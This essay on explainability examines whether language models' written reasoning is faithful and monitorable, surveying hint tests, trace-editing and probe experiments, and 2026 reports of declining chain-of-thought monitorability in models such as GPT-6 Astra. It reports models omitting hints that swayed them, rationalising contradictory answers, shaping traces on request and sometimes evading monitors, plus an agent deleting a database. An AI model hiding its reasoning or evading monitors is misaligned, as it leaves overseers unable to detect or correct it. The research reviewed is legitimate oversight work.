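Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for important decisions. Günther and colleagues quote her judgement that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". The alternative is an *interpretable model*, whose logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a person to follow. The bank's rule, "Approve if income is adequate and there is no past default", is a complete model of this kind, and anyone who reads it can tell what would happen to every applicant. Giving the two conditions shares of 0.5 each is no shorter than stating the rule, and it doesn't show that an applicant must meet both.

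Later work has strengthened this argument. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves that a modest shift towards inputs on which a simplified explanation fails is enough to expose its error. The results of Günther and colleagues weaken the case for post-hoc methods, because the explanations become informative exactly when the model is simple, and a simple enough model needs no separate explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues note that many equally accurate models often exist for the same task. A lender may choose among them on other grounds, including readability, and if one of them is readable, choosing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

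The usual argument for post-hoc methods is that interpretable models are often not accurate enough. Lundberg and Lee observe that on large modern datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, and post-hoc methods let people keep that accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a method that works on any model also lets people compare models of different kinds. They also point out that a model with a simple form can still be unreadable, because nobody can take in a weighted sum of several thousand features.

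An interpretable model's rules, like the rules MYCIN printed, show how the system reached its answer but not whether the rules are sound. Whether a loan rule is sound, for example, depends on whether people like the applicant repay their loans.

Much of the dispute is about an empirical question: how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model. For a loan decision based on a few dozen recorded facts, a bank can find out by training both a readable model and a black-box one and comparing their errors. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is hard to reject. Nobody can run this comparison for language models, because no one knows how to build an interpretable one. In a position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for such systems.

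## Does the reasoning a model writes out show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out what looks like an explanation before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length, and these models can produce thousands of tokens for a single question. The text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it is in ordinary language and usually leads up to that answer.

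Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that, without further checks, nobody should assume a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm for the third side, then adds up the sides to get 30 cm. Every step is correct, but the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, and a model that remembered its perimeter could have written exactly the same lines.

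### Coming before the answer is not the same as causing it

Call the prompt x, the trace t and the answer y. The model produces the trace first and then the answer, so the probability of a particular pair is

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

Here p(t | x) is the chance that the model writes trace t in response to prompt x, and p(y | x, t) is the chance that it then gives answer y, given both the prompt and the trace.

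The formula is a rule of probability that would hold even if the trace had no influence on the answer, so it doesn't show that the model uses the trace to get from the question to the answer. The trace influences the answer only if p(y | x, t) changes when t changes. That probability may stay the same, because the prompt is still part of the input and the model can compute the answer directly from it.

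Suppose a model answers "30 cm" with probability 0.98 after the correct trace, 0.97 after a trace with the wrong third side, and 0.97 after a row of dots. The trace then has almost no effect on the answer. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.10 and 0.25, the answer would depend heavily on the trace. The formula is true in both cases, and a person who sees only the original trace and answer cannot tell which case it is. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point, that sampling the reasoning before the answer does not imply that the reasoning causes the answer.

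A reasoning trace can influence the answer and still mislead readers. For example, a remark in the prompt might push a model towards refusing a loan, and the model might write an argument for refusal that never mentions the remark. The argument may well make refusal more likely, but a reader wouldn't learn that the remark was decisive.

### Four criteria for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements. *Causal relevance* means that the written steps affect the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. *Causal dependence* means that the conclusion comes only from the written reasoning. Suppose the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The 32 then comes from the false line, not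 from the written steps about Pythagoras.

*Completeness* means the trace describes every critical cause of the answer, but not necessarily every activation. *Soundness* means the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logical validity.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three criteria, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues concede this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, although they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. Most experiments test only one or two of relevance, dependence and completeness.

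### Hint tests

A *hint test* is the most common check on completeness. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt that points to a different answer. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the cue presumably caused the switch, and calculate

score = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint / all switched answers

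Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers.

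Those models came before reasoning models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints it had followed about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces omitting the hint tended to be longer than those mentioning it, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and a judge (another language model) decided that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint's influence. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with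 no strong link to size. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

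DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. The scoring method certainly affects the result. When Young scored the same traces by searching for telltale phrases first and using language models only for unclear cases, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A vendor's hint-test score is therefore hard to interpret without the hints and the scoring method.

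Other results suggest that models mention some kinds of hint far more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

### What the user sees

Many products show users only the final answer, sometimes with a short explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same experiment where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Young searched the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

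| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

So in more than half the cases, a reader could have found the hint in the trace but not in the answer. The extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained hint words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did.

These figures are rough. The word lists include ordinary terms such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear by accident, especially in a trace of several thousand tokens. The prompt asked the models only to select an option, so an answer without reasons isn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer doesn't find out about the hint.

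### Cues that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's own message. An agent such as the one at PocketOS also takes in files, emails and the output of commands, and any of these can affect what it does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. This evidence came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

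They then looked at answers that matched the user's leanings and counted the reasoning traces that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message.

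Coincidental matches may explain part of the gap. Answers matched the cued side only about half the time, and some of them would probably have matched without the cue, in which case there was no decision to follow the cue for the reasoning to record. If cues from tools have less influence, more of the matches after a tool call will be coincidences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a good score on an ordinary hint test carries over to agents.

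A more basic limit of hint tests is that they cover only the influences a researcher thought to plant. A model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out something else that affected its answer.

### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests overstate the problem. They say any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test, and then examined those failures in other ways.

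One was to sample more traces. They generated 128 per question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a batch of k mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the small models reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or in visual marks beside the options, extra samples made little difference for any of the small models. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint.

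This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure can only rise as k grows. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its traces, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar curves for every kind of hint. But a model that almost never mentions metadata would produce a flat curve for metadata and a rising one for professors, which is roughly what they found. In any case, a person who receives one trace from the model in the example has a 13% chance of learning about the hint.

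Their better argument separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let c be the trace the model writes without the hint, c_h the trace it writes with the hint, and p(prompt, trace) the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(prompt with hint, c) − p(prompt without hint, c)

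indirect effect = p(prompt without hint, c_h) − p(prompt without hint, c)

They measured the indirect effect by giving the model the original prompt, without the hint, along with the trace it had written when given the hint. If the hinted answer has a 10% chance with the original trace and a 50% chance with the new one, the indirect effect is 0.4. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though, according to the judge, these traces never mentioned the professor.

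However, only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on traces that did not contain the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed.

So a trace that leaves out a hint can still help to produce the answer, but this doesn't help the reader much. Suppose a loan officer's note says "I'd turn this one down", and the model then writes about the applicant's short credit history and high rent. Those sentences may really have made a refusal more likely, but the applicant who reads them doesn't learn about the note. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, this trace fails on completeness, which they count as part of faithfulness. The disagreement is partly about what to call the failure. A trace that omits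 the deciding factor is equally unhelpful to anyone who wants to know what decided the case, whether it is called "incomplete" or "unfaithful".

### Deleting and altering steps

Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. This tests relevance and dependence without researchers having to guess at hidden influences. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

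The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two to get 7.2%, the correct option. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written arithmetic.

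Models were no more accurate with a string of dots in place of the trace than with no trace, and rewording the trace lowered accuracy only slightly. So on those tasks, neither extra computing time alone nor information hidden in the choice of words explained the benefit of reasoning. A trace could also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than they did in any other set except algebra. On most tasks, larger models relied on their traces less than smaller ones did.

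An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in reasoning traces from an agent based on GPT-4o. One altered trace started from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, yet the final answer was almost identical to the original. The later steps often contradicted the reversed step and returned to the usual view, so the model may have used its written reasoning to correct the error. Khanzadeh instead takes the unchanged answer as proof that the reasoning was only for show. The audit covered only 30 traces.

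Stable answers and unfaithful traces may occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers mostly stay the same with and without a trace when the model already leans strongly towards one, while unfaithful traces were more likely when it leaned weakly. Someone who uses unchanged answers to find unfaithful traces could therefore be looking at the wrong questions.

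A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a trace with a sentence missing may be unlike anything the model would write. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the loss of that sentence's content or the strangeness of the edited text.

A finer version of this test treats the trace much as LIME treats a message. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one step at a time and measure how much less probable each later step becomes. They then fit a linear model that gives every earlier step a weight for its influence on every later one. The method needs about one run of the model per step and access to token probabilities, but not activations. It can show, for instance, that step 3 had no direct effect on the answer but a large effect on step 7, which did affect the answer. Like LIME,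 it describes behaviour around one example, and it cannot find a cause that never appears in the text.

### Asking the question both ways round

Hints and edited traces are artificial, so they might cause the unfaithfulness they are used to detect. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used only ordinary questions, in pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that answers No to both must be wrong once, and the two traces may show how it justified the contradiction.

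Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered No, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered No, as it did in 126 of 200 attempts. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but a model that relied on the first argument would have answered Yes to the second question.

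To rule out random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. When the researchers drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the flagged pairs still qualified.

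A different wording might also make a model recall different facts, in which case each trace could accurately show how the model reached that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out, but they report two findings against it. Models sometimes kept their facts the same for one version of a question and changed them for the other, and a model's leaning towards one answer could be partly detected in its activations before it started to reason.

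The low rates mean that contradictions are rare, but they don't measure how often traces are unfaithful. Suppose a model judged which of two rivers is longer by which is more famous. It would answer Yes to the question and No when the rivers were swapped, so it would pass the test every time. Its traces could still cite lengths in kilometres that had no effect on its answers.

The same researchers also found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached the correct result through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. When asked about that step separately, the models classified it as illogical. If the written argument does not support a correct answer, the model probably reached that answer some other way.

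### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

With internal access, researchers can check whether a model has settled on an answer before it writes a word of reasoning. They use a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models on yes-or-no tasks. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning, and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer Yes and No:

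direction w = average activations before Yes − average activations before No

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. Probes are often scored by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen Yes case a higher score than a randomly chosen No case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. On judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, the probes scored above 0.99 for all five models. On logical deduction, where written reasoning usually improved accuracy more, they scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

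A probe might detect something that only correlates with the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions, which also had some effect. The traces changed to match the new answers. For example, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi now wrote that Messi was a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In other cases the model listed true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. However, the intervention rarely flipped the answers of a reasoning model.

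The written reasoning can also change an answer that a probe can find early. On questions about anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, and deleting the trace seldom changed the answer, so the models did not need their reasoning to answer these questions. But when Cox and colleagues substituted a misleading trace, each of the five models changed its answer more than half the time.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the reasoning trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could predict the answer from the text. On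 the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind its activations. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. They call the surplus text performative. Not all of the text was performative, though, because backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

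*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning trace after each step to find where the answer settles, then trains probes to detect that point without cutting. The probes worked across several model families. In some tasks the answer settles very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of its reasoning, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than the prompt's text did, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, but by the end its AUC was 0.976. That final score may be misleading, because by then the activations may simply contain a copy of what the model has just written. Only a probe of activations from before the reasoning can show that the decision preceded it.

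In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps halfway through a small model's reasoning and measured how its activations changed. The model was checking whether requests for playlists were harmful. Its activations soon returned to their earlier course in cases the researchers classed as easy, but stayed shifted for several steps in hard cases. However, a case counted as hard only if such edits had already damaged the model's performance, so the longer shift in those cases is not surprising.

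These experiments and the 2023 results on truncated traces suggest that the written steps affect the answer more when the model cannot answer without them. On an easy question, a model can write a long, careful-looking trace that has almost no effect on its answer.

### Running the reasoning as a program

Instead of testing whether the answer depends on the trace, a designer can make sure that it does. Lyu and colleagues proposed a method called Faithful CoT, which Young describes in *Lie to Me*. A language model translates the question into a program, for example in Python, and an ordinary computer then runs the program to get the answer. For the triangle, the program might be:

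third_side = sqrt(5² + 12²)

answer = 5 + 12 + third_side

In the formula at the start, p(y | x, t) is now 1 if y is the output of program t, and 0 for every other answer. Once the program is written, the prompt x has no further effect, so a memory of the 5-12-13 triangle or a false hint can affect the answer only by changing the program, where anyone can see the change. Readers can also alter a line and run the program again to find out what that line does. The computer ignores comments in the program, so they may not describe what it does accurately.

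The method only works for problems that a program can express, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and not for judgements such as whether a letter of complaint is sincere. Young also mentions a looser approach by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which the model breaks a question into smaller ones before answering. This improved faithfulness but did not guarantee it, because a neural network still produces the final answer.

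Even with a program, the step from question to program, p(t | x), is as opaque as any other output of a language model. Suppose a model writes a program that refuses a loan if debt exceeds 40% of income. The program fully explains why an applicant at 43% was refused, but it doesn't show why the model chose 40% rather than 45%, or whether the loan officer's note influenced that choice. A bank could run a hint test for the note's influence by removing the note and checking whether the model still writes 40%.

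## When does a model have to reason in readable text, and is that changing?

A model can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. If a task needs a longer sequence, the model must write down an intermediate result and continue from there, so the text becomes part of the computation. This is why written steps matter more on hard tasks, and it is the best reason to take reasoning traces seriously.

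### Why some tasks need written steps

Suppose a bank wants to know who ultimately owns company A, which has applied for a loan. According to the company register, A belongs to B, B belongs to C, and so on for ten links, up to K. A toy network has four layers, each of which can look up one owner.

Each layer starts from what the layer below it found, so one pass gets the network from A to E. A longer prompt doesn't help, because all its tokens go through the same four layers. But if the network writes "E", that token enters at the bottom on the next pass, which gets it from E to I. It writes "I", and a third pass covers the last two links. With L layers and T tokens written before the answer,

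longest possible sequence of steps = L × (T + 1)

Here that is 4 × 3 = 12, enough for ten links. Anyone reading the trace can see two companies that the network passed through and check both against the register.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring reasoning traces partly on the structure of the standard transformer, the design behind most language models. In this design, information moves only upwards through the layers, so the top layer's results can get back to the bottom only as written tokens. A long enough piece of reasoning therefore has to use the trace as working memory. Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a related distinction between traces that rationalise an answer and traces that compute it.

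The argument does not cover the many harmful actions that need very little reasoning. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a single call, and a model could produce one like it without writing out any reasoning first.

Counting links also overstates how many layers a task needs, because the ten lookups don't have to happen one after another. A network that worked on the whole register at once could use its first layer to connect each company to its owner's owner. The second layer could combine those connections to span four links, the third eight and the fourth sixteen. Four layers would then be enough to get from A to K without writing anything down. Whether a real network learns this shortcut depends on its training. The number of layers limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing, but it doesn't show how close a given model gets to that limit.

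Finally, the text has to carry the intermediate result, but the formula doesn't require plain words. A model could in principle encode "E" in an abbreviation or in its choice between two synonyms. The rewording tests on a 2023 model found little sign of this, but they don't show whether later models do it.

Models also write out a lot of reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues give this tendency as a second reason to read traces, but it is easier to lose than a structural need to write reasoning out.

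### Faithfulness and monitorability

Even when a model does its computation in a written trace, the trace is useful to an overseer only if the overseer can extract the relevant fact from it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the model and on the observer, which is often another language model, called a monitor.

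OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases left alone)

A monitor's score is the share of bad cases it flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, and it does not depend on whether the trace was faithful. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears no good ones.

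Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers too often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the other, and they offer two case studies.

In the first, DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Li and colleagues found a direction in its activations associated with the written step "identifies a vulnerability", then held the activations along that direction at their average value while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the written step reflected internal processing that influenced the verdict, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

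A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their verdict matched the human grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted this. A human expert with the same materials rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen.

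The second case study was a hint test in which the model read a note saying that an expert favoured a wrong option. GPT-5.4, acting as monitor, correctly sorted all 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers. However, it had been given the correct answers, and every changed case ended in the hinted option, so a rule that ignored the traces would also have scored 22 out of 22. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of finding a small part of the network that produced the effect, but none worked. The model mentioned the expert in 73% of the traces, but the researchers could not confirm that these mentions reflected how the note had affected the model.

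Neither study separates the two properties cleanly. In the first, the evidence of faithfulness is weak, and the jurors' task depended more on security expertise than on a faithful trace. In the second, the monitor hardly needed the trace. Still, the jury's failure doesn't show that DeepSeek-14B's traces are unfaithful, nor does GPT-5.4's perfect score show that they are faithful. An auditor told that a vendor "monitors the model's reasoning" should ask what the monitor is meant to detect and how often it detects it.

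### What a summary leaves out

A monitor's success also depends on which version of the reasoning it receives. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access, running from the computation itself to the text that a customer reads:

- **Tier I:** the model's activations and the causal pathways through them.
- **Tier II:** the raw reasoning trace.
- **Tier III:** a processed trace, such as a summary that the developer releases in place of the original.
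- **Tier IV:** the explanation shown to users in an interface or report.

Each step down the list can lose information. Suppose an agent's raw trace contains "this is probably the staging volume", then "I haven't checked", then "most likely fine". A summary might read "The agent identified the staging volume and deleted it." Li and colleagues list hedging, backtracking and self-correction among the things a summary may remove, and an investigator would need these to judge how sure the model was. A summary can also add coherence that the raw trace lacked or claims that it did not support. How often this happens is an open question, because their experiments used only activations and raw traces.

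OpenAI says that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra.

### The decline reported in 2026

An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. It also noted a widespread worry that this advantage was fragile. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the worry in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* and asked developers to publish monitorability tests.

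In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. Monitors that saw both the trace and the model's actions also generally did worse, while monitors that saw only the actions did better.

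Much of the decrease came from Astra's traces being shorter and more often empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but on two others it did not. In one of those two, a set of health questions, a cue in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its trace looked independent of the cue. Even so, Astra's final answers on those questions acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did.

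Astra can also do far more than Sol without writing anything. UK AISI gave models competition mathematics problems, allowed no written reasoning, and measured the *time horizon*, the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes, though Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but the result indicates how much work the model can do between written steps.

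OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Readers have less reason to trust a trace that the model can shape on request. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but OpenAI has seen no evidence that it hides reasoning in unrelated text. The necessity argument therefore still applies to Astra, but to fewer tasks.

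Google DeepMind reported a milder change in October. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes its statement that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", although the model's trace remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". For traces of the same length, Argon's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On 2 December, UK AISI summarised its own tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

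### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI looked for causes in a study published in November. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined both unwritten reasoning and controllability. One of the factors was *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(actual next token))

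Developers first train a *base model* to predict text and then train it further to be useful. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Base models with lower perplexity and some changes of architecture led to better reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call reasoning without a trace and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

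A LessWrong post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), gathers further evidence that lower perplexity, which means better text prediction, is linked to more unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, the loss of monitorability is hard to avoid, because the purpose of the first stage of training is to make models better at predicting text.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to produce more monitorable traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for traces that carry information about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. Nobody has shown that it works on a model like Astra. The reward also doesn't ensure that a trace reveals what caused a decision, because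 a trace can predict a loan refusal very well without mentioning the loan officer's note that led to it.

### Recurrent depth

A developer can also directly increase how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In a *looped transformer*, also described as having *recurrent depth*, the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Each run uses the same weights and starts from the activations that the previous run produced.

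sequential steps per pass = layers used once + (layers in the loop × number of runs)

If the toy network runs its two middle layers three times, it gets 2 + (2 × 3) = 8 steps per pass instead of 4. It can now go from A to I before it writes anything, so E never appears in the trace.

Looped models, which reuse layers, are attractive because they can need less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less. Looped models can still write out their reasoning, although Kahn writes that their only readable output is the final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model does, but doesn't suppress the reasoning trace.

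The technology publication The Information reported in early September that Astra uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, an online guide, quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published the design, and Davies and Bearman, whose account runs to October, write that the company has not categorically confirmed the looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on LessWrong, guesses that the model uses three or four loops.

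Pachocki accepts that monitoring traces may get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the jump in Astra's controllability. That assurance doesn't cover the jump in unwritten reasoning, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do increase unwritten reasoning. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, though, extra depth probably doesn't fully explain why its time horizon is more than eight times Sol's. Astra may simply use its layers better, like the network that covers all ten links in a single pass.

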